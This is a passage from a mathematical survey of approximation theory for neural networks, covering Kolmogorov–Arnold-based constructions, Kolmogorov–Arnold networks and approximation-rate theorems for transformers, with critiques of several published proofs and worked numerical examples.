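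The network has dm(m+1) units in the first hidden layer and m²(m+1)^d in the second. If the target lies between −1 and 1 and never changes by more than the largest change in any input, Kurková's conditions for a maximum error of 0.1 require m = 41 with two variables and m = 84 with six. The second layer then has about 3 million units with two variables and 2.7 × 10^15 with six.

Only the weights from the second hidden layer to the output depend on the target. The others are the same for all targets with the same bounds on their size and rate of change. Learning the target is then a linear regression, a much easier problem than training a whole network.

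Kurková acknowledged that by 1991 Cybenko and others had already proved that one hidden layer is enough for universal approximation. She defended her two-layer construction on the grounds that it is direct and gives the number of units. But for Lipschitz targets and an error of order 1/m, standard methods need about m^d parameters, while Schmidt-Hieber (2020), in *The Kolmogorov-Arnold representation theorem revisited*, calculates that Kurková's network needs more than m^(d+4).

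### Interleaving the digits of the inputs

Schmidt-Hieber looked for a version of the theorem that leads to networks of the standard size. He started from space-filling curves, continuous curves that pass through every point of a square or cube. If each point had a single position on the curve, any target function could be written as a function of that position alone. But by a theorem of Eugen Netto, a continuous curve that fills a square must pass through some points more than once, so something in the construction has to be discontinuous.

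One way to turn two numbers into one is to interleave their digits. The point (0.25, 0.62) becomes 0.2652, from which we can recover both coordinates. This needs only functions of one variable and addition, because we can insert zeros between the digits of each number, shift one number by a place and add the two. The outer function then decodes the sum and returns the target function's value.

This outer function is discontinuous even for very simple targets. Numbers just below 1/2 begin 0.0111… in binary and decode to points near (1/2, 1), while numbers just above 1/2 begin 0.1000… and decode to points near (1/2, 0). Almost equal codes can therefore decode to points on opposite sides of the square.

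Schmidt-Hieber separates such codes by writing the binary digits in base 3:

f(x_1, …, x_d) = g( 3 · Σ_p 3^(−p) φ(x_p) )

The function φ doubles each binary digit of its input, inserts d − 1 zeros between successive digits and reads the result in base 3. For example, 0.75 and 0.25 are 0.11 and 0.01 in binary. Interleaving their digits gives 1, 0, 1, 1, and doubling these gives 0.2022 in base 3, which is 62/81. So g(62/81) = f(0.75, 0.25). The two codes that met at 1/2 are now 1/3 and 2/3.

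The codes use only the digits 0 and 2 in base 3. The numbers between 0 and 1 that can be written this way form the Cantor set, which is full of gaps, and g only has to be defined on that set. One outer function g and one inner function φ are enough, but φ is discontinuous. With two variables, it jumps from 0.083 to 0.667 at x = 1/2.

In return, a bound on how fast the target varies gives a bound on how fast g varies. If two codes are less than 3^(−kd) apart, their first kd digits agree. The two points then agree in the first k binary digits of every coordinate, so no coordinate differs by more than 2^(−k). If the target is Hölder continuous with exponent β, it follows that g is Hölder continuous on the Cantor set with exponent

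β log 2 / (d log 3)

For a Lipschitz target of six variables (β = 1, d = 6), the exponent is about 0.105, so two codes must be 729 times closer together to halve the bound on the change in g. The exponent cannot be improved in general, because even a target equal to a single coordinate attains it.

The exponent of 0.105 is below 1/6, the limit from the counting argument for outer functions on an interval, but the Cantor set is smaller than an interval. Covering it takes about r^(−0.63) intervals of length r, compared with r^(−1) for the whole interval. To know g to within ε, we need intervals of length about ε^9.5, and so about ε^(−6) values. Storing a Lipschitz function of six variables on a grid to the same accuracy takes the same number, up to a constant.

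The match fails for smoother targets. When the target is a single coordinate, which has infinitely many derivatives, the outer function still has an exponent of only 0.105. Schmidt-Hieber's theorem therefore covers only β up to 1, and he leaves open whether the construction can exploit higher smoothness.

### The ReLU network that follows

Schmidt-Hieber turned the formula into a network of ReLU units, whose activation function is max(x, 0). The first part of the network extracts binary digits. The first digit of x is 1 if x is at least 1/2. Subtracting half of this digit from x and doubling the result makes the next digit the first. Starting from 0.6875, the network computes 0.375, 0.75 and 0.5 in turn and obtains the digits 1, 0, 1, 1.

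After processing K digits of each input, the network adds the pieces to form the code. A final hidden layer with 2^(Kd) + 1 units interpolates g between the possible codes. The network has 2K + 3 hidden layers, but almost all of its weights are in this last layer. Schmidt-Hieber concludes that Kolmogorov's formula is more like a deep network, in which most layers compute the inner function, than a network with two hidden layers.

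ReLU units can only approximate the jump at 1/2 by a steep ramp, and the network's error may be large for inputs on a ramp. These inputs fill a very small part of the cube, so the theorem bounds an average of the error and not its maximum. This average is at most 2(Q + M) · 2^(−βK), where Q is the Hölder constant of the target and M is its largest absolute value.

The table compares the constructions for a target with Q = M = 1 and β = 1, and an error of at most 0.1. The grid stores the target's value at the centre of each small cube. For the networks, the table gives the number of units in the largest layer.

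| Construction | Error measured | Two variables | Six variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid of stored values | maximum | 25 | 15,625 |
| Kurková's network | maximum | 3.0 million | 2.7 × 10^15 |
| Schmidt-Hieber's network | average | 4,097 | 6.9 × 10^10 |

Schmidt-Hieber's network grows at the same rate as the grid as the error shrinks, but the network is much larger. Its error bound has larger constants, and 2^(Kd) magnifies them.

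Precision is also a problem. With six variables and K = 6, neighbouring codes can be as little as 1.3 × 10^(−17) apart, which is too close for ordinary computer arithmetic to distinguish near 1.

The network memorises the target's values on a fine grid and looks them up. Schmidt-Hieber notes that other researchers had already built a very similar network without Kolmogorov's theorem, by numbering the small cubes and interpolating between the stored values. The theorem is one way to derive the network, but using it does not make the network smaller.

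As in Kurková's construction, only the weights at the end of the network depend on the target function. Small changes in the target cause only small changes in these weights, unlike in some very deep networks that pack several function values into one number. Schmidt-Hieber suggests starting training from his construction, with random output weights, but leaves the experiment to later work. He also compares the construction to pre-training, in which engineers reuse the early layers of a trained network and retrain only the last layer on new data. In practice, retraining all the layers works better, so the early layers of real networks are less universal than Kolmogorov's inner functions.

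### Assuming well-behaved outer functions

Networks for general Lipschitz targets cannot avoid exponential growth by using Kolmogorov's theorem. Some researchers have therefore considered only targets with well-behaved outer functions.

*Error bounds for deep ReLU networks using the Kolmogorov–Arnold superposition theorem* (Montanelli and Yang, 2019) starts from Braun and Griebel's algorithm, which needs finer grids for targets that oscillate more. Montanelli and Yang consider targets for which no round needs a grid with more than C digits per coordinate. The slopes of the approximate outer functions then grow only in proportion to the number of rounds.

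With d variables, Montanelli and Yang's network needs a number of weights proportional to (1/ε)^((1+log₂(d+1))/2), up to logarithmic factors, where ε is the maximum error. The exponent is 1.9 for six variables and 3.0 for 32. For general Lipschitz targets, the best exponents for very deep networks of this type are 3 and 16, respectively. Their exponent depends on d only because the inner function becomes rougher as d grows.

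With six variables, the constant in front contains a factor of about 10^26 if C = 1 and 10^157 if C = 2.

The class of targets is also very small. If no round uses more than C digits, the algorithm keeps reusing the same grids, and its corrections add up to a combination of fixed functions, one for each grid point. With six variables and C = 1, there are 14^6 grid points, so every target in the class is a combination of the same 7.5 million functions. For every C the class lies in a finite-dimensional space, and by Baire's theorem almost all continuous functions lie in none of these spaces.

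Lai and Shen (2023), in *The Kolmogorov Superposition Theorem can Break the Curse of Dimension*, made a more natural assumption. They use Lorentz's version with a single outer function and call a target K-Lipschitz if this function is Lipschitz. If its slope is at most C, a ReLU network with two hidden layers and (6d+2)n parameters has a maximum error of at most

C(2d+1)² / n

For C = 1 and an error of 0.1, this gives about 64,000 parameters with six variables and 8.2 million with 32. The inner functions are rough, but they do not slow the rate, because they are increasing. A function made of n straight pieces can approximate any increasing function, however rough, to within 1/n of its total rise if each piece covers an equal share of the rise.

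Lai and Shen prove that K-Lipschitz functions can approximate every continuous function arbitrarily well. The proof replaces the outer function with a polynomial, which is always Lipschitz on a bounded interval. But the Lipschitz constant C can grow without limit as the approximation improves, so the proof doesn't give a single approximation rate for all continuous functions.

The counting argument that limits the slopes of outer functions also shows that some Lipschitz targets need C of order ε^(1−d), which is about 100,000 for d = 6 and ε = 0.1. Lai and Shen's bound is then about 6 billion parameters, and it again grows exponentially with d.

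It is hard to tell which targets have a small C. Constant functions do, and we can construct others by inserting a Lipschitz function g into Kolmogorov's formula. Such a target gets its form from the inner functions, so there is no particular reason for it to resemble a function that arises in practice. Lai and Shen call it an open problem to characterise the functions with moderate outer functions. They propose a numerical test for the K-Lipschitz property, but a test at finitely many points can miss a steeper slope between them.

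They also ran experiments with basis functions made by substituting narrow bumps for g and smoothing the results. They fitted these functions by least squares to targets of two and three variables, first using values on a full grid of about n^d points and then using a selection of at most about nd points, with similar errors. The selected points do not depend on the target, so they can be reused for many targets. However, a full grid is still practical in two or three variables, and the experiments do not show how the method scales to many more.

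An assumption about the target function itself would be easier to check. Lai and Shen mention such a result for band-limited functions, which contain no frequencies above a fixed limit. For these functions too, a proof based on Kolmogorov's theorem avoids the curse of dimensionality.

### Kolmogorov–Arnold networks

In 2024, Ziming Liu and colleagues used the theorem to design Kolmogorov–Arnold networks (KANs), which learn their one-variable functions. Each connection between two units applies its own function of one variable, and each unit only adds up its inputs. The functions are usually splines, which are piecewise polynomials joined smoothly at the points of a grid, and training adjusts their coefficients. This answers Girosi and Poggio's objection about learning, since a spline on a fixed grid has a fixed set of parameters. Mukherjee and Talukdar define KANs and prove the main approximation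 theorem.

Kolmogorov's formula is a KAN with two layers, one for the inner functions and one for the outer functions. KANs can have more layers, which may allow smoother functions. Liu and colleagues give the example

f(x_1, x_2, x_3, x_4) = exp( sin(x_1² + x_2²) + sin(x_3² + x_4²) )

A three-layer KAN can represent this target with smooth functions. The first layer squares the inputs and adds the squares in pairs, the second applies the sine and adds the results, and the third applies the exponential. A two-layer KAN may need rough functions to do the same. The three-layer network has 11 connections. With cubic splines on ten intervals, each connection has 13 coefficients, for a total of 143, whereas a grid with ten cells per variable would store 10,000 values.

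The approximation theorem assumes that the target is exactly equal to some KAN whose one-variable functions all have k + 1 continuous derivatives. Replacing these functions with splines of degree k on G intervals then gives an error of at most

C_f · G^(−(k+1))

With cubic splines (k = 3), doubling G divides the bound by 16. The approximation's derivatives up to order k also converge to those of the target, but the bound loses one power of G for each derivative.

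The proof replaces the layers with spline approximations one at a time. Each replacement introduces a small error, which the later layers can magnify. The total error is at most the sum of these errors after magnification. The exponent of G does not depend on the number of variables, because every spline has only one input. But the constant C_f depends on the target and on the chosen representation, so it can grow with the number of variables. It can also grow with depth, because if each layer can triple an error, ten layers can multiply it by 59,049.

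Kolmogorov's theorem does not provide the smooth representation that this result assumes, because its inner functions are necessarily rough. Vitushkin's theorem implies that some targets with k + 1 continuous derivatives have no smooth representation of this kind, however many layers we allow. The assumption is easy to check for a target with a known formula, like the example above, but usually impossible to check for a target known only from data.

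Cybenko's theorem is also enough to prove that KANs are universal, without Kolmogorov's theorem. A weighted sum is a KAN layer whose functions are all straight lines, and applying an activation function to each unit is another KAN layer, so ordinary networks are special cases of KANs with general one-variable functions.

More recent theorems do not assume a smooth KAN representation. In a 2026 survey, Mukherjee and Talukdar report a 2025 result by Anastasis Kratsios and Takashi Furuya that KANs with residual connections approximate functions in Besov spaces at the optimal rate. Besov spaces are a family of function classes defined by a flexible measure of smoothness, and they can include functions with irregular spots. The optimal rate still suffers from the curse of dimensionality, but the theorem means KANs can match the best general methods on a class of targets defined without reference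 to KANs. Mukherjee and Talukdar write that no one has yet rigorously compared KANs with ordinary networks in both approximation rates and number of parameters.

*Kolmogorov–Arnold stability* (2025) studies whether the exact representation survives when an adversary distorts the values inside the network by a continuous, reversible change of coordinates. We know the distortion and may choose new outer functions to compensate. The representation survives any countable list of such distortions. For continuous families of distortions, the argument runs into difficulty because there may be no bound, common to the whole family, on how much a small change in the input of the new outer functions can change their output.

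## A Jackson-type rate for a transformer with one layer and one head

Lai and Shen obtained an approximation rate for feed-forward networks by assuming a well-behaved outer function. Jiang and Li (NeurIPS 2024) do something similar for transformers. They prove that every continuous target has the same form as their network, then derive a rate for the targets for which the functions in this form are well-behaved.

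### Fitting Kolmogorov's theorem into the network

The form is

H_t(x) = F( Σ_s softmax[ ρ(x(t), x(·)) ](s) · f(x(s)) )

The same f, ρ and F have to work at every output position t.

Ostrand's theorem, by contrast, gives a separate formula for each position:

H_t(x) = Σ_q g_{t,q}( ψ_{q,1}(x(1)) + … + ψ_{q,τ}(x(τ)) )

Here q runs from 1 to 2τd+1. The inner functions ψ are the same for every output position t, and only the outer functions g depend on t. Since position-encoded tokens from different positions lie in separate regions, f can apply ψ_{q,1} to the first token, ψ_{q,2} to the second, and so on. Attention then sums the results, and F applies the outer functions.

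If all the attention weights were equal, the weighted sum would be the same at every position, and so would the output. Jiang and Li therefore let ρ(u, v) be log 2 when u and v lie in the same region and 0 otherwise. Softmax then gives each token a weight of 2/(τ+1) on itself and 1/(τ+1) on every other token. The function f also returns each token's position. At position t, the weighted sum of these positions is (1 + 2 + … + τ + t)/(τ+1), which is different for every t, so F can apply the outer functions for position t.

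An earlier version of the same paper, *Approximation theory of transformer networks for sequence modeling* (Jiang and Li, 2023), used equal weights and restored the position through a residual connection, which the later version leaves out.

With two tokens that are single numbers (τ = 2, d = 1), Ostrand's theorem needs five outer functions for each position. The attention weights are 2/3 and 1/3 at position 1, and 1/3 and 2/3 at position 2. The position number averages to 4/3 and 5/3, respectively. F also receives five sums, one for each q:

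position 1: ( 2ψ_{q,1}(x(1)) + ψ_{q,2}(x(2)) ) / 3

position 2: ( ψ_{q,1}(x(1)) + 2ψ_{q,2}(x(2)) ) / 3

The outer functions need ψ_{q,1}(x(1)) + ψ_{q,2}(x(2)), without the doubling.

### Removing the doubled term

In Jiang and Li's proof, F multiplies the sum by τ+1 and subtracts ψ_{q,t}(x(t)). This step does not work as written, because F receives only the sum and not its separate terms. For example, at position 1, inner values of 0.3 and 0.2 give 2 × 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.8, and inner values of 0.1 and 0.6 give 2 × 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.8. But the outer function's input should be 0.5 in the first case and 0.7 in the second.

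F also receives the sums for the other four values of q, but for some valid inner functions these are not enough to tell the two cases apart. Take inner sums of the form φ_q(x(1)) + 2φ_q(x(2)), ignoring the position encoding so that both tokens lie between 0 and 1. The Baire argument for Kolmogorov's theorem, which used φ(x) + √2·φ(y), also works with 2 in place of √2 if no whole-number relation holds between the constants on the flattened intervals. At position 1, attention doubles the first term, so F receives multiples of 2φ_q(x(1)) + 2φ_q(x(2)). All five of these are the same for the tokens 0.2 and 0.7 as for 0.7 and 0.2, so with these inner functions no F can return even the first token.

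One repair gives each output position its own block of 2τd+1 numbers. In block t, the function f halves the t-th inner function and leaves the others alone. At output position t, attention doubles the halved function, and the sum in block t becomes

( Σ_{s≠t} ψ_{q,s}(x(s)) + 2 · ½ψ_{q,t}(x(t)) ) / (τ+1) = ( Σ_s ψ_{q,s}(x(s)) ) / (τ+1)

F determines t from the position number, takes block t, multiplies it by τ+1 and applies the outer functions. In the example, the first block now gives the correct value, 2 × 0.15 + 0.2 = 0.5. The position number takes only τ separate values, so we can define F on each of them and extend it continuously between them. The repair needs τ(2τd+1) + 1 numbers per token, which is 11 for the example and 521 for the toy sequence of eight tokens with four numbers each.

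Another repair, which requires f to return fewer numbers, uses a detail of Ostrand's proof. At each level, Ostrand covers the space of each token with small patches and gives every patch a value that is a multiple of 1/r, with a different prime r for each token. Fractions between 0 and 1 with different prime denominators can be recovered from their sum, even after we double one of them. With denominators 3 and 5, the equation 2a/3 + b/5 = 16/15 has only one solution with a below 3 and b below 5, which is a = 1 and b = 2. Ostrand also keeps the ranges of different sums apart by a margin that allows for τ small errors. If we allow for τ+1, the same inner functions work with any one of them doubled. The outer functions can then take the doubled sums as inputs, and f needs to return 2τd+2 numbers, or 66 for the toy sequence.

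### A representation without Kolmogorov's theorem

Both repairs use Kolmogorov's theorem, but the representation does not need it. The theorem makes F a sum of one-variable functions, whereas Jiang and Li allow F to be any continuous function of all the numbers it receives. The function f can therefore copy the token at position s into the s-th of τ slots and fill the other slots with zeros. After attention, the slots contain the whole sequence, with each token multiplied by a known weight. F identifies t from the position number, divides out the weights and computes H_t.

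This takes τd+1 numbers per token, 33 for the toy sequence. Jiang and Li's theorem allows 2τd+1, so it is true as stated despite the gap in its proof. However, attention now only passes the sequence on to the final feed-forward block, which has to compute the entire target.

The attention scores in these constructions are also very simple. Jiang and Li's ρ is a sum of τ products, one for each region, so its rank is τ. A single product is enough if we use different weights. We can set ρ to t when the query comes from position t and the key from position 1, and to 0 for all other keys. With two tokens, the weight on the first token is then 0.73 at position 1 and 0.88 at position 2. These weights depend only on the positions, so F can divide them out as before. A ρ of rank 1 is therefore enough for every continuous target, and its rank does not distinguish easy targets from hard ones unless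 we also consider how complicated F and f are.

The three functions are far from unique in other ways as well. Adding any function of u alone to ρ(u, v) changes nothing, because it raises all the scores at one output position by the same amount and softmax cancels it. This affects an example in which Jiang and Li show that mixing the inputs can make a target more complex. They start with the coupling

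ρ(u, v) = 1 + 2 sin(2πu) sin(2πv)

which has rank 2. Replacing v by u + v raises the rank to 3. They add that other representations might have a different pattern, and this is indeed the case, because softmax cancels the constant 1. Without it, the ranks are 1 and 2.

Jiang and Li's Proposition B.1 deals with this non-uniqueness. Its proof uses a sequence whose tokens all equal some u, so the weighted average is f(u) and the output is F(f(u)), whatever ρ is. But the position encoding rules out such sequences, so the argument does not apply to the targets in the theorem.

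### Singular values and the three complexity measures

How well the network's sum of m_h products can match ρ depends on the singular values of ρ. We can write

ρ(u, v) = σ_1·a_1(u)·b_1(v) + σ_2·a_2(u)·b_2(v) + …

where each a_k has a mean square of 1 and the product of two different ones averages to zero. The same holds for the b_k. The singular values σ_k are non-negative and in decreasing order. This extends the singular value decomposition of a matrix to functions. As with matrices, the best approximation in mean square with m_h products keeps the first m_h terms. Its mean squared error is the tail sum σ²_{m_h+1} + σ²_{m_h+2} + …, so a small m_h is enough if the singular values fall quickly. According to Jiang and colleagues, the same idea works for recurrent encoder–decoder networks, which compress the input sequence into one vector. There, the length of that vector limits the rank.

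Jiang and Li use three measures of a target's complexity.

C_1 measures how fast the singular values σ_k fall. It is the smallest c such that σ_k ≤ c·k^(−α) for every k, where α > 1/2 is fixed.

C_2 concerns the feed-forward blocks. Jiang and Li assume that feed-forward networks with budget m_FF can approximate a function g with error at most C_FF(g)/m_FF^β, and C_2 is the sum of these constants for F, f and the parts of ρ. In Barron's theorem, for example, β is 1/2 and C_FF is a moment of the function's Fourier transform, an average of its frequencies weighted by their strength.

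C_0 measures how much the later parts of the network can magnify earlier errors. It is the product of the Lipschitz constant of F, the largest absolute value of f, and a bound on the functions a_k and b_k.

For each measure, Jiang and Li take the lowest value over all choices of F, f and ρ that represent the target. The theorem then bounds the error, added up over the output positions and averaged over all input sequences:

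average error ≤ τ²·C_0·( C_1 / m_h^(2α−1) + C_2·m_h^(β+1) / m_FF^β )

The first term comes from cutting off the expansion of ρ after m_h products and the second from the feed-forward blocks.

### Deriving the bound

The derivation starts at the output. Let z be the weighted sum in the target, ẑ the one in the network, and K_F the Lipschitz constant of F. Then

|F(z) − F̂(ẑ)| ≤ K_F·|z − ẑ| + |F(ẑ) − F̂(ẑ)|

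The last term is the error of the final feed-forward block, which is at most C_FF(F)/m_FF^β.

The difference between z and ẑ arises because the network computes both f and the attention weights only approximately. The error in f is again of order 1/m_FF^β. The error in the weights depends on the error in the scores. Jiang and Li use a Lipschitz constant of 1 for softmax, so softmax does not magnify the error. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) proves that the exact constant is 1/2 for a family of norms, including the sum of absolute values. The weight errors therefore add up to at most half the sum of the score errors.

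The scores are wrong partly because the network has only m_h products. This gives the tail sum. In addition, the first feed-forward block only approximates the functions a_k and b_k in those products. It has to compute 2m_h such functions, so each one gets a budget of order m_FF/m_h and has an error of order (m_h/m_FF)^β. Adding up m_h products with errors of this size gives

m_h·(m_h/m_FF)^β = m_h^(β+1) / m_FF^β

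The earlier version of the paper had m_h^β in the numerator. That is enough if α > 1, because the k-th product is weighted by σ_k and the singular values then have a finite sum.

Because of the second term, m_FF must grow together with m_h. Suppose that τ²·C_0, C_1 and C_2 are all 1, α = 1, β = 1/2 and m_FF = 10,000. The bound is then 1/m_h + m_h^1.5/100. It falls from 1.01 at m_h = 1 to 0.31 at m_h = 5, and then rises to 0.70 at m_h = 16. The bound rises because the derivation divides a fixed m_FF among more functions. The best achievable error does not rise, since a network can leave the extra products at zero. For β = 1/2, the second term goes to zero only if m_FF grows faster than m_h³.

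### Checking the exponent and the constants

The exponent 2α−1 belongs to the squared error. If σ_k ≤ C_1·k^(−α), the tail sum is at most

C_1² / ( (2α−1)·m_h^(2α−1) )

The proof inserts the tail sum into a bound on the average absolute error, without taking the square root. If every score is off by 0.1, the mean squared error is 0.01, but the average error is still 0.1. The average absolute error is at most the square root of the mean squared error, so the argument gives

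C_1 / ( √(2α−1)·m_h^(α−1/2) )

The constant C_1 also suggests this slip. Doubling ρ quadruples the tail sum, but the theorem's bound contains C_1 only to the first power, as the square root of the tail sum does.

For α = 1, the exponent drops from 1 to 1/2, so to halve the first term we must quadruple m_h instead of doubling it. The table lists how many products are needed to bring the truncation error down to 0.01 when σ_k = k^(−α).

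| Exponent α | Products needed without the square root | Products needed with the square root |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 3 | 15 |
| 3 | 2 | 5 |

For comparison, m_h is 64 in each head of ViT-B/16, an image transformer that Jiang and Li use in an experiment. The correction matters a great deal when the singular values decay slowly and little when they decay quickly.

The faster rate may still hold for many targets. If the errors concentrate on a few pairs of tokens, their average is much smaller than their root mean square. The exponent 2α−1 is also correct if we measure the error of the whole network in mean square, but for the average absolute error the proof establishes only α−1/2.

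The feed-forward block must therefore grow faster too. With α = 1 and β = 1/2, halving the bound in the theorem requires doubling m_h and multiplying m_FF by 32. With the corrected exponent, it requires multiplying m_h by 4 and m_FF by 256.

The tail sum also doesn't by itself control the error in a token's attention to itself. It bounds the squared error averaged over all pairs (u, v), and the pairs with u = v form a line of zero area, so an approximation could have a small average error and still be far off on that line. Every output position uses a score from this line, ρ(u, u), when it attends to its own token.

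We can fix this with extra products. For each position t, m products handle attention to other tokens. Their query factor is zero unless the query comes from position t, and their key factor is zero if the key comes from position t. One more product for each position supplies the score ρ(u, u) as a function of the query alone, multiplied by a key factor that is 1 for keys from position t and 0 for all others. The total is m_h = τ(m+1). Restricting ρ to fewer pairs cannot increase its singular values, so for a fixed sequence length the rate is unchanged and the constant becomes larger.

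Minimising the three measures separately is also a problem, because the derivation uses the same F, f and ρ throughout, and a choice that makes C_1 small may make C_0 or C_2 enormous. Suppose log 2 in Jiang and Li's representation is replaced by log(1+ε) for a tiny ε. Each token still gets slightly more weight on itself than on the others, so a steeper F can still identify the position. All the singular values shrink to zero with ε, so the lowest possible C_1 is zero for every continuous target, and the first term of the bound would vanish.

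The remedy is to fix one choice of F, f and ρ and use its constants throughout. With all three corrections, the bound becomes

average error ≤ K·( C_1 / m^(α−1/2) + C_2·m^(β+1) / m_FF^β ), where m_h = τ(m+1)

The number K depends on τ, α and β, on the Lipschitz constant of F, and on the largest values of f and of the functions a_k and b_k. We may choose F, f and ρ to minimize the whole right-hand side, but we may not minimize each constant separately.

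### Targets without finite complexity

In an appendix, Jiang and Li infer that the complexity measures are finite from the fact that the functions are continuous on compact sets. But such functions can have unbounded slope. The slope of √x on [0, 1], for example, grows without limit as x approaches 0, so the function has no Lipschitz constant. It also has no finite Fourier moment of the kind Barron uses, since a finite moment would limit the slope.

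Kiselman's construction shows that continuity alone does not guarantee a power-law rate for polynomial approximation, and the compactness argument is not specific to transformers.

Which functions are rough depends on the representation. In the representation from Kolmogorov's theorem, f need not be rough if the tokens fill a cube, because Fridman's inner functions are Lipschitz. The roughness of the outer functions, which we showed by counting, carries over to F. F then generally has no Lipschitz constant, so C_0 is infinite for this choice.

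In the representation with slots, F is essentially the target itself. If the target is Lipschitz, so is F, with a constant larger by a factor of about τ+1. Kolmogorov's theorem is the worse choice in this respect. But with slots, F has to handle 32 variables for the toy sequence. For general Lipschitz functions of 32 variables, β is at most 1/16 even for very deep ReLU networks, so halving the error takes about 65,000 times the budget. The Jackson-type theorem then gives the same curse of dimensionality as for a feed-forward network that receives the whole sequence.

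Targets with finite complexity can still approximate every continuous target. For every ε > 0, the multivariate Weierstrass theorem gives a polynomial within ε of the target. If we represent this polynomial with slots, F is smooth, f only copies numbers, and ρ is constant on each pair of regions, so all the measures are finite.

This does not give a rate for the original target. The total error is ε plus the bound for the polynomial, and the constants in that bound depend on ε. If the target is not Lipschitz, the slopes of the polynomials grow without limit as ε shrinks, and the Lipschitz constant of F grows with them. Lai and Shen's K-Lipschitz functions had the same limitation.

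### Targets for which the bound is useful

The theorem is most informative when ρ has a low rank and f returns only a few numbers, however long the sequence is. The feed-forward blocks then approximate functions of a single token, which has d variables, and a function F of a few variables. None of these functions takes all τd variables of the sequence as input, so the curse of dimensionality depends on the size of a token and the length of f's output. The sequence length enters the bound only through the factor τ².

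A weighted average of nearby measurements is a good example. Let each token contain a location z and a measured value y, both between 0 and 1. The target at position t is an average of all the values that gives more weight to nearby locations:

H_t = Σ_s e^(−(z_t − z_s)²)·y_s / Σ_s e^(−(z_t − z_s)²)

This is softmax with the score −(z_t − z_s)² = −z_t² + 2z_t·z_s − z_s². The term −z_t² is the same for every s and cancels. The other terms need two products, z_t times 2z_s and 1 times −z_s², so m_h = 2 is enough. The function f returns y, and F returns its input unchanged. Order doesn't matter, so the network needs no position encoding.

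The network has to approximate only one function, z². A piecewise linear function with 50 equal pieces matches it to within 0.0001. An error of that size in every score changes the output by less than 0.0001, whether the sequence has ten tokens or a million. For a sequence of 32 such tokens, a grid with ten cells per variable would have 10^64 cells.

The same two products can also find the nearest measurement almost exactly if we multiply the score by a large number. With a factor of 10,000, the network needs 5,000 pieces for the same accuracy. The rank is still 2, but C_1 is 10,000 times as large. The rank of ρ therefore does not measure how sharply attention can focus.

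The factor τ² in the bound is often too pessimistic because the derivation adds up the errors for all pairs of tokens at full size. Attention weights sum to 1, so an error in f changes the weighted sum by at most its largest value at any single token. If the score errors are also uniformly small, as in the example, the error at each output position does not grow with the sequence length.

Jiang and Li interpret targets of this form as operations on a graph. The tokens are the nodes, and ρ computes the strength of the connection between two tokens from their values. An earlier version of their paper gives the example of gravitational acceleration in a set of particles, where each particle is a token and the connection strengths are proportional to mass divided by squared distance.

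This target does not quite have the required form if attention reproduces these strengths. Doubling all the masses doubles the accelerations, but the softmax weights stay the same because they always sum to 1, so F needs another way to recover the total strength. For example, each token can have a fixed score of 0 for itself. Its weight on itself is then 1/(1+Z), where Z is the total strength of the other connections, and f can include position markers that let F recover this weight. These markers take up more numbers as the sequence gets longer, so the length of f's output then depends on τ.

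According to *The Effect of Attention Head Count on Transformer Approximation* (2025), the theorem, like most such results, is an upper bound. A target may be easy for a transformer to approximate even if every representation we try has large constants. Since there are infinitely many choices of F, f and ρ, computing the singular values for one choice cannot show that a target is hard to approximate.

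The type of error also limits how others can use the theorem. Kim, de Wynter and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation-Preserving Optimization in Generalized Eigenspace*, propose a method for fine-tuning a language model without erasing what it learned earlier. The method uses text generated by the model as a substitute for the original training data. To motivate this, they prove that a sufficiently expressive transformer can reproduce the distribution of the training text. For texts of T tokens, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions, is at most

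T·( −log(1−δ) + 2η )

Here δ is the amount of smoothing applied to the true probabilities to avoid zeros, and η is the largest error in any logit, the score from which the model computes a next token's probability. To keep the bound below 0.1 for texts of 500 tokens, δ + 2η must be below about 0.0002, so every logit must be accurate to within about 0.0001.

To estimate how large a network this takes, Kim and colleagues assume a Jackson-type rate for transformers. Jiang and Li's theorem cannot guarantee the accuracy they need. With a finite vocabulary and a fixed length, a text has only finitely many possible beginnings, and the network has to be accurate on every one that can occur. The theorem bounds an average error over a continuous space of sequences, in which any finite set of points has zero volume, so a network could meet the bound and still be wrong on every text in the language.

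## Transformers built from the theorem for Hölder functions

Jiang and Li's rate is useful only if the functions used to represent the target are well-behaved. Other proofs cover every continuous or Hölder continuous target with a network that stores the target's values on a fine grid. The feed-forward blocks store these values, and attention only has to give each token enough information to identify the whole sequence.

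### Identifying the sequence

A feed-forward block processes one token at a time, so it can return the right output only if the token already carries information about the rest of the sequence. Yun, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2019), in *Are Transformers universal approximators of sequence-to-sequence functions?*, illustrate this with the sentences "I am happy" and "I am Bob". The word "I" has the same embedding in both, but a target function may require different outputs for it. They define a contextual mapping as a function that gives each token occurrence in a finite set of sequences a unique number. A feed-forward block can then use that number to look up the output.

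Averaging the tokens does not distinguish (0.1, 0.4) from (0.2, 0.3), since both have the same average. Yun and colleagues instead use many attention layers. Feed-forward blocks first round every input to a grid of width δ. Each attention layer then picks out the tokens with one grid value and raises them by 1/δ times the gap between the largest and smallest numbers in the sequence.

For example, if the two tokens are 0.2 and 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the layer for the value 0.2 raises the first token by 10 × 0.3 to 3.2. The layer for 0.5 then raises the second by 10 × 2.7 to 27.5. This number identifies the original pair, because 27.5 = 90 × 0.3 + 0.5, where 0.3 is the original gap and 0.5 the larger token. A last layer adds 1,000 × 27.5 to both tokens, so that each identifies the pair.

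The network is universal with two heads of size 1 and four hidden units in each feed-forward layer, whatever the length of the sequence, and only its depth grows. The theorem doesn't state how large a network is enough for a given error, but the proof gives the number of layers in terms of δ. With three tokens of two numbers each and δ = 0.01, the construction uses 10,001 attention layers to identify the sequence and on the order of 5 × 10^11 feed-forward layers to look up the outputs.

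Kajitsuka and Sato (2023), in *Are Transformers with One Layer Self-Attention Using Low-Rank Weight Matrices Universal Approximators?*, reduced the attention part to one layer with one head. Earlier proofs had treated softmax as an approximation to hardmax, which puts all the weight on the token with the highest score. A hardmax head copies that token's value and ignores the others, so it can miss changes in them. Kajitsuka and Sato proved that a single hardmax attention layer cannot be a contextual mapping, even with several heads.

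Softmax gives every token some weight, so the weighted average depends on all of them. In their construction the scores are proportional to the values being averaged. The average is then the Boltzmann operator, which maps numbers a_1, …, a_τ to

Σ_s a_s·e^(a_s) / Σ_s e^(a_s)

For the pair 10 and 5 the result is 9.9665, and for 10 and 0 it is 9.9995. The result is close to the larger number, and the other one can be worked out from the later digits. Kajitsuka and Sato prove that different sets of numbers give different results if the numbers are far enough apart. One number per token is therefore enough to identify the set of tokens in the sequence, and the query, key and value matrices need only have rank 1.

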